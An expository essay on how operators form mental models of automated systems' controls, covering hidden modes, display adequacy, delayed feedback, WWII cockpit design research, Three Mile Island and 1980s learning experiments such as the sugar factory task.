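# How operators understand the adjustable controls of autonomous systems

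## What an operator has to know about a control

Aircraft autopilots, industrial robots, lane-keeping cars and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer all control their own moment-to-moment actions. Their operators influence them mostly by changing settings, such as a target altitude, a following distance or a spending limit. To choose a setting well, an operator has to predict how it will change the system's behavior, and people often predict wrongly. Psychologists, engineers and accident investigators have studied why since the 1940s, starting with the levers in aircraft cockpits and recently including AI agents.

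A hypothetical delivery drone illustrates most of the difficulty. The drone flies its routes without a pilot, and its ground station has one dial, one button and a two-digit display. The dial sets either the drone's cruising speed, in kilometres per hour, or its battery reserve, the percentage of charge at which it abandons the delivery and returns home. The button switches the dial between the two. When the display reads 30, an operator who wants the parcel to arrive sooner turns the dial up to 35. The display then reads 35 whichever setting has changed. The drone flies faster if the dial was on speed, but if it was on battery reserve, the speed stays the same and the drone turns back earlier, perhaps with the parcel still on board.

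An operator is anyone who supervises an automatic system and can change its settings, whether at work or at home. Controls are the things an operator acts on, here the dial and the button. Settings are what the controls change, here the speed and the reserve. A mode is a state of the machine that determines what its controls do, and this drone has two. The operator believes that there are two modes, that the button switches between them, and that the dial controlled speed an hour ago. These beliefs make up a mental model, which the operator uses to predict what the drone will do because it is out of sight.

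### Supervising a machine that steers itself

Engineers call the drone operator's job supervisory control, which means setting goals and limits for a machine that does the moment-to-moment control itself. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described it as two loops with a computer between the person and the process. The computer measures and corrects the process in the inner loop, while the person reads the computer's reports and gives it new instructions in the outer loop. Sheridan listed the person's tasks as planning, teaching the computer by giving it commands, monitoring how it carries them out, discovering when it has finished or failed, intervening or reprogramming it, and learning from experience. Turning the drone's dial is teaching in this sense, and an operator who sets it wrongly may find out only much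 later, while monitoring.

In Sheridan's diagrams, the person and the software can each have a model of the process, and the two may disagree. Sheridan distinguished how much a model asserts, which he called knowledge, from whether it is right, which he called calibration. He measured knowledge by the drop in uncertainty. If two modes are equally likely, an operator who feels certain that the dial is on speed has one bit of knowledge, even if the dial is on reserve. One of his measures of calibration is C = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), where *p* is the probability that the operator's model gives to each possible state and *q* is the probability in the reference model, ideally the truth. A larger C means a worse match. If the operator gives the true state zero probability, C is infinite, and Sheridan pointed out that no amount of evidence can then correct the belief by the usual rule for updating probabilities.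 This is an idealization, since real people do change their minds. Still, it shows why an operator who never learned that the drone has a second mode is a greater concern than one who is unsure which mode it is in.

### From intention to action, and from display to understanding

Even an operator with a correct model has to turn a goal into a dial position, then judge from the display whether the goal was met. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, described these as two gulfs the operator has to cross. Norman (1986) developed the idea in *Cognitive Engineering* and credited the metaphor to Hutchins and Hollan. He attributed the difficulty to the need to translate between people's goals, which they have in their own terms, and the machine's physical variables.

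The gulf of execution is the gap between intention and action. Norman divided the process of bridging it into four steps: forming an intention, working out a sequence of actions, carrying it out, and making contact with the machine's input devices. The drone's operator wants the parcel to arrive by noon, but the ground station accepts only a number. The operator therefore has to work out what speed is needed, which dial position gives that speed, and whether to press the button first.

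The gulf of evaluation is the gap between a system's display and the operator's understanding of what has happened. To bridge it, the operator perceives the display, interprets it and compares the result with the goal. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but whose only meter shows the current level. That person has to watch the meter for a while, remember earlier readings and subtract. A second gauge showing the rate of change removes this work, although the operator could already calculate the rate from the first meter.

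Hutchins and colleagues insisted that practice helps a user cross the gulf between a goal and the system's commands more quickly but does not narrow it. They quoted an expert in a terse text editor who thinks of deleting a word, finds that his fingers have typed the two-letter command, and wonders how anything could be more direct. That directness comes from his practice rather than the editor's design. People who never become that fluent memorize one or two fixed settings that roughly do the job when they face too many controls, as Norman wrote in *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013). A drone operator who always leaves the dial at 30 is doing this, and the setting will work until the wind picks up.

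### When a display is enough

An operator can predict what a system will do from its display only if the display holds enough information. Sometimes it doesn't, and then no skill in reading it will help. In *Abstract models of interactive systems*, Dix and Runciman (1985) describe this problem using the example of a computer user who comes back from getting a cup of tea and has forgotten exactly what they typed before. They write that the user can tell from the screen what their next commands will do only if "things that look the same are the same".

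Their model was made for programs such as text editors, where nothing happens unless the user types. A drone also has weather, so the condition needs one more term. Let *s* be the state of the machine, including whatever is out of sight, *u* the operator's action and *e* the environment. The next state is then *f*(*s*, *u*, *e*), and the display shows *h*(*s*), which is usually only a part of *s*. The display suffices only if, for any two states *s*₁ and *s*₂, any action and any environment,

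*h*(*s*₁) = *h*(*s*₂) implies *h*(*f*(*s*₁, *u*, *e*)) = *h*(*f*(*s*₂, *u*, *e*)).

Two states that look alike must still look alike after the same action in the same environment. If this holds for each action, it also holds for any series of actions, because the condition applies again at each step.

An operator can see the drone fail by flying two of them on the same route in the same wind. Each click of the dial changes the setting by five.

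| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| The dial is on | speed | battery reserve |
| Speed | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Battery reserve | 20% | 30% |
| Display now | 30 | 30 |
| Display if the operator presses the button | 20 | 50 |
| Display if the operator turns the dial up one click | 35 | 35 |
| What that click does to the flight | it speeds up to 35 km/h | it turns home at 35% charge |

The display fails the condition because the two panels look the same, but when the operator presses the same button on each, one shows 20 and the other shows 50.

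In the last two rows, the panels still match after a click of the dial, but the flights differ. The condition as written misses this because it requires only that the display let the operator predict the next display. A blank panel would pass, since all its states look alike, so the condition is necessary but weak. A stricter version uses what the operator cares about, *g*(*s*), which here is the speed flown and the charge at which the drone turns back. It requires that *h*(*s*₁) = *h*(*s*₂) implies *g*(*f*(*s*₁, *u*, *e*)) = *g*(*f*(*s*₂, *u*, *e*)). The drone fails this version on the dial, which is where the harm occurred.

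Printing "km/h" or "%" after the number would help a lot, because the operator could then tell which quantity the next click will change. The button could still surprise the operator, because the other value is hidden. A panel that shows both numbers and the current mode passes both versions of the test, at least for a drone this simple.

Real machines have far more in their state than a panel can show, as Dix and Runciman knew. They remarked that a program that met their condition on a single screen could be little more than a notice board. Their solution was to let the user look around. Someone who scrolls from the top of a document to the end and back has seen all of it, and they asked that this scrolling leave the document unchanged. The drone's operator can try the same thing by pressing the button twice. Drone A shows 30, then 20, then 30 again. But a drone with the dial on reserve,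 a reserve of 30 and a speed of 20 would show the same series, so the operator learns both numbers but not which is which. The check also takes time, and the drone, unlike a document, keeps moving while its operator looks.

If a control meets the condition, there is a rule the operator could learn that links what they see and do to what happens next, though the control may still be difficult to use. If it doesn't, the operator cannot learn the rule from the panel alone, however long they work with it, so researchers later wrote programs to search designs for such failures before anyone had to fly them.

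### Four kinds of hidden effect

A hidden effect is a consequence of a setting that the operator cannot see or infer from the display when choosing the setting. The effect may depend on a mode that the display doesn't show, involve another variable, come late, or fail to occur. These cases need different fixes, so it helps to know which one applies.

The effect of the drone's dial depends on a mode that isn't displayed, and the same is true of the equals key on a basic pocket calculator. When the display reads 4, pressing equals gives 7 if the user has just typed 3, plus, 4, but leaves the 4 unchanged if the user has typed only 4. The calculator stores the pending addition without displaying it, and a small plus sign in the corner would fix this.

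Adjusting a control can also change a variable the operator meant to leave alone, as happens in a bath with separate hot and cold taps. In Norman's analysis, the bather cares about the water's temperature and total flow, but the taps control the flow of hot and the flow of cold. Total flow is the sum of the two and temperature depends on their ratio, so opening the hot tap for warmth also fills the bath faster, and anyone who wants warmer water at the same rate has to turn both taps. Nothing on the hot tap shows this, though the bather soon notices. Plumbers eventually switched to a single lever that sets the flow when moved in one direction and the temperature when moved in the other. Norman judged this clearly superior but admitted that a first-time user can no longer see how the tap works. The drone has the same problem on a larger scale, since changing its cruising speed also changes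 how far it can fly on its charge.

Norman's example of a delayed effect was his own refrigerator. It had one control marked "freezer" and another marked "fresh food", with instructions to set both and allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. He complained that by then one no longer remembers what one did, and so cannot correct it. If two such refrigerators have the same settings, but one was set this morning and the other last week, their panels look identical while their milk is at different temperatures. Feedback on what an action did is of little use when it comes this late. A preview of what the action would do would be more useful, and designers have since built displays that provide one.

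The refrigerator was slow to respond, and its two controls also interacted. Norman suspected that it had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, with one knob adjusting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. He thought the real fault was that the controls suggested a false model of the machine, and that explaining the true one plainly would make the task much easier. Essence of Software's *conceptual models*, an essay that returns to the example, disputes this. Relabelling the controls "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would arguably make the labels true, but the refrigerator would still be hard to regulate because it lacks suitable controls. The objection seems right about the gulf of execution, the difficulty of working out which actions will achieve a goal. An owner who wants colder milk and unchanged ice cream would still have to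 work out how to move both controls together. But accurate labels would at least let the owner predict the direction of each control's effect, which the old ones did not. Neither new labels nor new knobs would shorten the 24-hour delay. Norman's praise for the single-lever tap, which changed the control rather than its label, suggests that he was closer to his critic than their disagreement implies.

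Sometimes the expected effect never occurs. Someone comes home to a chilly room and turns the radiator valve from 2 to 5, unaware that the boiler is off, and no heat comes. For the first few minutes, a radiator that is going to warm up feels the same as one that never will, so the person assumes the heat is delayed and waits, and may turn the valve further in the meantime. The number on the valve shows only the setting someone chose. The drone's display has the same defect. When the dial is on speed and set to 60, the display still reads 60 in a headwind that holds the drone to 40, and the operator will learn of the difference only if the panel also shows the measured speed.

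## Aircraft levers and control rooms, 1947 to 1979

When people set machines wrongly, psychologists long tended to look for the fault in the person. Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, complained that they had usually accepted the engineer's machine as finished and had only helped people adapt to it. Paul Fitts led the psychology branch of the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio. The US Army Air Forces set up the branch in 1945 to study how equipment could suit its users.

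One story collected in Fitts (1947), *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, shows how the same mistake can be blamed on the operator or the equipment. A pilot describes a B-29 bomber flight from Newfoundland to Morocco during which engine number one began to backfire. The flight engineer hurried to clear it, pulled the control for number four by mistake, and left the aircraft on two engines for a while. Engines are numbered from left to right for someone facing forward, but the B-29's engineer faced backward. Engine one was therefore on his right, while its control was on his left, and he pulled the control on the same side as the failing engine. The pilot mentioned that the engineer was inexperienced but blamed the direction of the seat. Both probably mattered, since a veteran would have had time to get used to the reversal, and a panel with its controls in the opposite order would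 have spared even a novice the mistake.

### Pilots' accounts of their errors

Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones looked for patterns in many such stories. The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) recounts that in 1947 they studied 460 errors in operating aircraft controls, using interviews and written reports. They also analyzed 270 errors in reading instruments, and the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) explains how they gathered these. They asked pilots and former pilots to describe an error they had made, or had watched someone else make, in reading an instrument, detecting a signal or understanding instructions. They kept every account anonymous and rejected any that were secondhand or lacked detail.

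They sorted the 270 instrument errors into nine categories:

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an instrument with several pointers or a rotating dial | 18% | Reading the altimeter wrong by 1,000 feet |
| Reading an indication in reverse and making matters worse | 17% | Reversing the direction of a bank |
| Misunderstanding a signal | 14% | Taking an arm reaching for a control as the signal to retract the landing gear |
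| Failing to see the markings clearly | 14% | Poor lighting, dirt or worn numbers |
| Confusing or failing to find instruments | 13% | Confusing the manifold pressure gauge with the engine-speed gauge |
| Trusting an instrument that was not working | 9% | Following a dead flight indicator |
| Misreading a scale | 6% | Reading "8" on a compass as 8 degrees instead of 80 |
| Suffering an illusion | 5% | Bodily sensations that conflict with the instruments |
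| Forgetting to check an instrument | 4% | Not looking at the fuel gauge before takeoff |

Pilots misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet in 13% of the accounts. Fitts and Jones concluded that pilots of every experience level made instrument-reading errors and that proper design should be able to eliminate most of these errors, though only after much more research.

These percentages are shares of the errors pilots described, which may differ from the shares of errors they made. Nobody counted how often the same pilots had read the same instruments correctly. The altimeter may appear so often because it was hard to read, but pilots also consult it constantly and are likely to remember misreading it by 1,000 feet. If a pilot died of an error, only a witness could report it. Fitts described collecting incidents this way as a technique for finding and defining problems, not a substitute for controlled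 experiments. His laboratory could use it to choose which instruments to examine, but not to estimate how many accidents a new design would prevent.

The categories for control errors seem to apply better beyond aviation than those for instruments. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) asked people similar questions about flying, driving and using computers, and found that drivers and computer users made very similar control errors.

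### Controls that pilots could tell apart by touch

Pilots notoriously confused the controls for the landing gear and the wing flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, who in 1942 became the first psychologist at the Aero Medical Laboratory, investigated B-17 bombers that were crashing on landing. According to the Association for Psychological Science, he noticed that the two controls were identical switches placed side by side. A pilot reaching for the flaps could retract the wheels on the runway by mistake. Manufacturing constraints ruled out moving the controls apart on existing aircraft, according to UX Magazine, so Chapanis gave them different shapes, a technique called shape coding. The landing gear got a knob shaped like a wheel, and the flaps got one shaped like a wedge.

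Conventional airplanes still have controls that pilots can tell apart by touch, according to The Mobility Forum. Their continued use does not show how many accidents they prevented. Measuring that would call for accident rates from before and after the change, and a way to separate the effect of the knobs from that of pilots' growing experience. The laboratory evidence for shape coding is easier to assess. Joseph Weitz, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces School of Aviation Medicine, reported three experiments in 1944 and 1945, which Fitts included in his 1947 volume.

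Weitz's volunteers faced a pair of lights, one red and one green, and a column of handles. The position of the red light relative to the green one told them which of four handles to pull. A correct pull brought up the next pair, and a wrong one turned the lights off for two seconds. After a few minutes of practice and a short rest, Weitz rearranged the handles for some volunteers and compared them with others whose handles stayed in place. Weitz reported each difference as a critical ratio, the difference between two averages divided by its standard error. A ratio above about 2 would arise by chance less than one time in twenty.

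In the first experiment, moving the handles did little harm as long as the handle for each function kept its shape (a ratio of 1.50). Volunteers who had learned on four identical cylinders and then switched to shaped handles in new positions did clearly worse than those who faced no change (3.18). In the second experiment, Weitz varied color as well as shape. Moving the handles hardly affected people who could tell them apart by these cues (1.74) but greatly slowed those whose handles all looked the same (4.05).

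The third experiment was closest to a dark cockpit, because a screen hid the handles. Here, moving the handles hurt performance considerably, whether or not their shapes differed. People with shaped handles still did better overall, both when the handles had moved (4.31) and when they had not (4.39), and they recovered from the move sooner. When people worked by touch alone, shape coding made the right handle easier to find but did not remove the habit of reaching for the old place. Weitz's volunteers had practiced for only minutes, so the habits of a pilot with hundreds of hours in another aircraft may be harder to overcome.

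The choice of shapes matters too. At Wright Field, William Jenkins found that people often confused flat-faced, sharp-cornered shapes with one another, however many sides they had, and even mistook a cube standing on one corner for a cube lying flat. He identified eleven knobs that people recognized almost without error, even when they wore gloves and held the knob for only about a second.

### When the effect comes late

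A distinctive knob helps a pilot find the right control, but it does not help anyone judge how far to move it when the result will take minutes to appear. Fitts described two problems that engineers face in any control system: lag, the delay between an input and its output, and oscillation, in which the output overshoots the correct value one or more times before settling. Lag can lead to oscillation because an operator who sees no response tends to keep adjusting.

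In a hypothetical factory, heated water flows down a long pipe to a thermometer. The water starts at 30 degrees, and the operator wants 38. Each mark on the heater's dial adds one degree, but the water takes three minutes to reach the thermometer. Once a minute, the operator reads the thermometer and turns the dial to correct half of the remaining difference.

| Minute | Thermometer | Dial after the operator turns it | Temperature this setting will produce |
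|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 | 34 | 14 | 44 |
| 4 | 38 | 14 | 44 |
| 5 | 42 | 12 | 42 |
| 6 | 44 | 9 | 39 |

The dial is in the right position after one minute, but the thermometer still reads 30, so the operator keeps turning the dial. At minute 4 the thermometer reads 38 and the adjustment looks finished, but hotter water is already on its way. The temperature rises to 44, falls to 33.5 by minute 12, and then rises again.

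In symbols, the thermometer reads *T*(*t*) = 30 + *d*(*t* − 3), where *d* is the dial setting, and the operator's rule is *d*(*t*) = *d*(*t* − 1) + *k*(38 − *T*(*t*)), with *k* = 0.5. The swings die away only if *k* is less than 2 sin(π/10), or about 0.62. An operator who tried to correct the whole difference every minute (*k* = 1) would make each swing larger than the last until the dial hit its stop.

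Automatic controllers can have the same weakness. The University of Cambridge has engineering students design one for a shower heater, partly to show them that feedback can become unstable when measurements are delayed. A person can instead turn the dial, wait three minutes and then judge the result, but this requires knowing how long the delay is, and nothing on the dial or thermometer shows it. Such delays can be serious in industry. Attwood (1969), in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, studied how people control the weight of paper during manufacture and singled out the very slow response of the process.

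A predictor display would show the operator the last column of the table. It uses a computer model that runs much faster than the process itself. The model starts from the current state and calculates what will happen over the next several minutes if the control stays where it is. The display draws the result as a curve and redraws it whenever the operator moves the control. In the factory, the curve would level off at 38 once the dial reached 8, and the operator could stop turning the dial two minutes before the thermometer moved.

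The curve will be wrong if the model has the wrong delay or starts from the wrong state. That state must include the water already in the pipe as well as the water at the thermometer. The computer also needs confirmation that the heater is following the dial setting. If the heater has failed and the model takes its state from the dial, the display will show a smooth rise to 38 degrees that does not happen.

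### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania faced a similar gap between what they had commanded and what had happened. The reactor's cooling system had a relief valve that opened automatically when the pressure rose too high. The valve stuck open in an incident a year before the 1979 accident, and the plant then installed an indicator light for it in the control room. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

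Suppose a valve like this sticks open once in every fifty times it is signaled to close. When the light indicates that the signal was sent, the chance that the valve is stuck open is still one in fifty, because the light looks the same whether or not the valve has closed. The light shows whether the signal was sent, but an operator who reads it as "valve closed" becomes more confident without any new evidence about the valve.

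Early on March 28, 1979, the main pump supplying water to the plant's steam system failed, as Marsh (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*. With nothing carrying heat away, the reactor's pressure rose, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically. When the pressure dropped again, the valve stayed open and cooling water escaped through it. The indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators did not recognize the leak. BTW Media lists other signs of it: an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling coolant pressure. The operators stopped the leak after about two hours and twenty-two minutes by shutting a second valve downstream.

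Showing the relief valve's actual state would have helped, but another failure that morning suggests that this is not always enough. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the emergency pumps for the steam system were running, but closed valves on both of their lines were blocking the water. Two lights correctly showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and the operator missed the other for reasons nobody could establish. Eight minutes passed before the operators realized the valves were closed.

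The commission also faulted the operators' training. They had never had specific instruction in the dangers of saturation, which is when the water around the reactor core reaches its boiling point and can turn to steam. The company that ran the plant believed that saturation had occurred in an incident the year before, but it had not stressed the hazard to them. When it happened again, they did not see what it meant. Better training might have led them to doubt the light, though they might not have needed to if the light had been better. A single accident can't show how much each change would have contributed.

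Other investigations had concluded that the fundamental cause was "operator error", because the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators or their supervisors had kept the emergency cooling on during its early stages. The commission agreed about the cooling and also found that the operating staff had made improper decisions and taken improper actions. But it held that operator error did not explain the fundamental causes. If the plant had only replaced its operators, the new crew would have had the same training and relied on the same indicator light.

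## How people learn a control: experiments of the 1980s and their successors

Better training might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but people have long disagreed about what it should contain. Some think operators should learn how the machine works so that they can reason out what to do. Others think operators should practice the right actions until they know them, and that only engineers need to understand the machine's inner workings.

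Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, found strong intuitions both that people need to know how a device works to operate it and that they don't, but neither had been well tested. They pointed out that almost anyone can make an overseas telephone call, though hardly anyone knows how the telephone network works. Some makers of word processors seemed to have concluded that their manuals should leave out how the system works. Most customers learned to use the machines anyway, although many of their mistakes seemed to come from not knowing how the system worked.

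### A panel with and without an explanation

Kieras and Bovair built a small control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two buttons and four lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. A person had to turn on the power, set the selector to "main" or "secondary" and press the matching button, then return the selector to neutral and turn the power off.

Forty paid volunteers learned to do this, half of them by rote. The other half first read a description of the panel as the control for a weapon on the starship in *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to a booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator supplied the weapon. Three lights showed whether the ship's power, the booster and the main accumulator were working, and the fourth flashed when the weapon fired. The secondary accumulator had no light. The description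 didn't explain how a booster or an accumulator worked inside. These volunteers had a diagram on the wall while they trained, and they had to answer every question on a quiz correctly before going on. Kieras reports in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* that the science fiction itself turned out to be unimportant.

Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for a working device and eight for various faults. They took one test immediately afterward, a second in which they were asked to simplify the procedures if they could, and a third a week later.

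| | With explanation | By rote |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken where one existed, after a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The explanation saved about 760 seconds of training over the ten procedures, but studying it took 1,141 seconds on average, so the group that received it took about six minutes longer in total. A trainer who only wanted people to get through the ten procedures quickly would have done better to skip it.

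The benefit of the extra minutes is clearest in the shortcuts people took. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put unnecessary steps into four of the procedures. When the booster is broken, its light stays off after the power comes on, and the weapon cannot be fired. The procedure they taught still required setting the selector and pressing the button before reporting the fault, which made seven steps when four would do. Volunteers were tested a week later, without being asked to use shortcuts. When they met this fault after a command to fire from the main accumulator, 72% of those with the explanation went straight to reporting it, compared with 32% of the others.

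The help was uneven across the ten procedures, and on seven of them the two groups' training times did not differ reliably. The largest gaps came on the two procedures where people first met a broken accumulator and had to fire from the other one instead. The rote group took 390 and 380 seconds to learn these, and the other group took 183 and 137. Trying the second accumulator is obvious to someone who knows that there are two stores of energy, but someone who has only memorized switch positions has to learn it as another arbitrary list.

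The explanation also made people more likely to conclude wrongly that the weapon could not fire, and so never press the button. This mistake accounted for 28% of errors in the group given the explanation and 5% in the rote group. Both groups did badly when the weapon itself was broken. The main accumulator's light was on, so the accumulator was fine and switching to the other was pointless, but 80% of the people with the explanation and 90% of those without it switched anyway. They seem to have reduced the fault procedures to a habit of trying the other accumulator before giving up.

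### Working out the steps

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the explanation helped because it let people work out the steps, and work them out again if they forgot. To test this, they gave ten new volunteers the same panel and no procedures. Five studied the explanation and five did not, and everyone talked aloud while trying to make the device work.

All five participants who had the explanation started with the main accumulator and succeeded after an average of 7.4 actions (the minimum was seven). Four of the five without the explanation started with the secondary accumulator, which takes only five actions, and needed an average of 26. When faults began to appear, the group with the explanation tried about nine actions per fault on their first run, while the group without it tried 23. By a third run, the group without the explanation was down to eight, level with the other group, although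 the experimenter judged that three of its five members were still making mistakes or hesitating when their time ran out.

In the recordings, people with the explanation talked about parts that had failed or were getting no power. People without it worked through the switches on the same panel from left to right, or guessed that the device would not work twice in a row. Some suspected the experimenter of changing the rules. "It seems totally random," one said. Ten people is a very small sample, but the difference was large and matched what Kieras and Bovair had predicted.

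They concluded that knowing how a device works helps when it lets the user infer what to do next, given a goal and the actions available. Such knowledge need not be deep, and it can be useless for a device like the telephone, where the steps are few and obvious. They expected it to matter most when memorized steps are not enough: when something breaks, when the goal is new, or when the operator has not used the machine for months. People can also misunderstand an explanation. A couple of the volunteers thought the selector sent power into an accumulator, when it only connected the accumulator to the weapon.

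### The sugar factory

An experiment published the following year seemed to suggest the opposite. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had people control simulated systems on a computer and then answer written questions about them. In the best-known simulation, the player runs a sugar factory and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. Each turn, the player chooses how many workers to employ and sees how much sugar the factory makes.

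Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds and *P* is output in thousands of tons, both between 1 and 12, then

*P*(*t*) = 2*W*(*t*) − *P*(*t* − 1).

The computer changes any result outside the range to the nearer limit, 1 or 12. On about two-thirds of turns, it also moves the output up or down by one at random.

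Even without the random part, the factory's output can rise and fall while the workforce stays the same. If output is 4 and the player keeps employing 600 workers, the next output is 12 − 4 = 8, the one after is 12 − 8 = 4, and it continues to alternate between 8 and 4. A player who sees output double may think the new workforce is working, but output halves again on the next turn.

To get from 5 to the target of 9, the player needs 2*W* = 9 + 5, so *W* is 7. But a player who reaches 9 with 700 workers and sensibly keeps them will fall back to 5, because 14 − 9 = 5. Holding output at 9 takes 900. In general, with a fixed workforce,

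*P*(*t*) − *W* = −(*P*(*t* − 1) − *W*),

so the gap between output and workforce changes sign every turn and never shrinks.

The screen shows the last output and the current workforce, which are all a player needs to predict the next output, apart from its random part. None of this information is hidden, whereas the drone's mode was. The factory therefore meets Dix and Runciman's condition, so there is a rule for the player to learn.

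Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction helped people answer more questions correctly but did not improve their control. Instruction did improve control when people also had to talk aloud as they worked, although talking aloud without instruction had no effect. Perhaps people did not use what they had been told until something made them put it into words.

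### Whether the players learned unconsciously

People who controlled the systems better tended to answer questions about them worse. Buchner and colleagues report that nine of the ten correlations between control performance and question scores in the 1984 study were negative. The average was −0.31, although only one correlation was significantly below zero on its own. Broadbent and his colleagues came to believe that people have two ways of learning. One is selective and effortful, and people can report what they learn. In the other, people passively pick up which events go together and find it hard to put what they learn into words. If the two interfere with each other, someone who gets better at running the factory might get worse at describing it.

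Eleven years later, Berry herself helped challenge this reading. She, Buchner and Funke laid the factory out as a table with a row for each of the 12 possible outputs and a column for each of the 12 possible workforces. Each of the 144 cells gives the next output. In a typical question from the 1984 study, people were given the current output and a new workforce and had to predict the next output, so the question tested knowledge of a single cell. Bad players visit more cells than good players, who find the target and stay near it. Bad players may therefore answer more questions correctly because they have seen more of the table, an explanation that doesn't require any unconscious process.

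They tested this on 38 students, who each played two blocks of 30 turns. In the second block, students who saw a larger number of different cells spent fewer turns on target (a correlation of −0.40) and later answered more questions correctly (0.37). Both results fit the argument, but the correlation it was meant to explain, between control and correct answers, was only −0.10 and could easily have been chance.

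Buchner and colleagues thought that a few students had learned either everything or almost nothing, which would mask the pattern in the rest. They used a statistical procedure to divide the students into two groups. The correlation between control and answers was −0.73 among the 28 students in the larger group and 0.61 among the other ten. The −0.73 is weak evidence, because the procedure had sorted students by the same two scores. But it had not used the number of cells each student saw, and in the larger group, students who saw more cells tended to have worse control (−0.67) and give better answers (0.64), as the argument predicts.

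In their second experiment, they gave half of 81 students a new target in every block, expecting these students to see more of the table and so know more about it. The students did see more, about 40 different cells compared with 31 for those whose target stayed the same. But they answered only 8.2 of 24 questions correctly, compared with 9.7. Buchner and colleagues suggested that there had been too many cells to memorize. Seeing more of a system seems to help only if each part comes up often enough to be remembered.

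They also showed how little a player needs to know to get a decent score. They simulated 5,000 players who employed 900 workers on every turn. These players were on target for an average of 10.3 turns out of 30, counting outputs of 8,000 to 10,000 tons as the experiment did. The students had averaged 7.6 turns in their first block and about nine in their second. The comparison is rough, because each simulated player met different random changes and the students all met the same ones. The simulated scores ranged from 0 to 29 by luck alone, so a single player's score is weak evidence of what that player has learned. Five of the students said they had tried to stay near 900 workers. Anyone who did so could score respectably without being able to predict what would happen after an output of 6,000 tons.

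None of this rules out unconscious learning. Buchner and colleagues said that their results concerned only the negative correlations, and that there was other evidence for a split between control and verbal knowledge. Their argument also does not explain why the 1984 instruction improved people's answers without improving their control. But it does remove the need to suppose that the two kinds of learning work against each other.

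### Why explanation helped on one machine and not the other

Running a factory and answering questions about it require different knowledge. Buchner and Funke (1993), in *Finite-state Automata*, treated what a user learns by practice as a mental copy of the machine's table, with some cells missing and others wrong. They thought this copy was built from several kinds of association. One kind links a situation to an action, such as an emergency to hitting the stop switch. Another links an action to its result, such as pressing the off switch to the machine shutting down. A player running the factory mostly needs the first kind, for example to employ 700 workers when output is 5,000 tons. On the questionnaire, people had to give the result of a stated action, which requires the second kind. Practice at choosing actions could easily improve the first kind without improving the second.

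Kieras and Bovair measured neither of these in isolation. They taught people what the parts were and how they connected, then recorded whether people carried out the right steps. Their panel required only short reasoning. If the booster light was off, nothing could fire, so the person should report the fault. In the sugar factory, even a player who knows the equation has to solve it for the workforce every turn while the output fluctuates. The two studies therefore need not conflict. An explanation that led almost directly to the next action improved performance, and Berry and Broadbent's instruction may have left the player too much to work out.

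If this is right, people should control the factory better when they are taught a rule for acting. One rule that follows from the equation is to set the workforce halfway between the current output and the target. With a target of 9, that means a workforce of 7 when output is 5, and a workforce of 9 when output is 9. None of these studies seems to have taught people that rule, but Buchner and colleagues describe a 1989 experiment by Stanley and others in which a simple rule of thumb for choosing actions significantly improved control in this kind of task.

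Practice also works less well for machines that hide more than the factory does. Buchner and Funke's example is a ticket machine that doesn't show how much money it has received, so each coin changes the machine's state but not its display. Some machines also return the coins if the customer waits too long, a change the customer did not command. Someone learning such a machine by practice alone will press the same button under the same display and get a ticket one time and nothing the next, like the volunteers who thought the panel was random. One sentence telling them that the machine keeps a count of coins it doesn't display would explain both results. Explanation would also help with conditions that come up too rarely to learn through practice.

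Random changes cause a related problem. When a player moves from 600 workers to 700 and output rises, some of the rise may be due to the new workforce, some to the factory's tendency to swing back and forth, and some to chance. *Controlling Uncertainty*, Magda Osman's 2010 review, made how people separate the effects of their own actions from what would have happened anyway the central question in research on changing systems. Osman drew on engineering, management, psychology, neuroscience and other fields, and has proposed that people can learn such a system either by trying to control it or by trying to predict it. The sugar factory suggests a reason to do some of each, since someone who only chases the target gets little practice at predicting what happens away from it.

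### A wrong belief that practice leaves alone

Practice can also confirm a mistaken idea of what a control does. For example, suppose a simple electric heater runs at full power until the room reaches the temperature on the thermostat, then switches off. It warms the room by two degrees an hour. The room is at 15 degrees, and someone who wants it at 20 sets the thermostat to 25 because they believe it works like a tap, so that a higher number makes the heat come faster.

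After two and a half hours the room is at 20, and they turn the thermostat down to 20, believing the higher setting heated the room faster. Setting it to 20 from the start would have taken just as long. They never try that on a comparable evening, and everything they do see fits their belief that the thermostat works like a tap, so they could go on like this for years. The belief causes a problem only when they forget to turn the thermostat down and the room heats up to 25.

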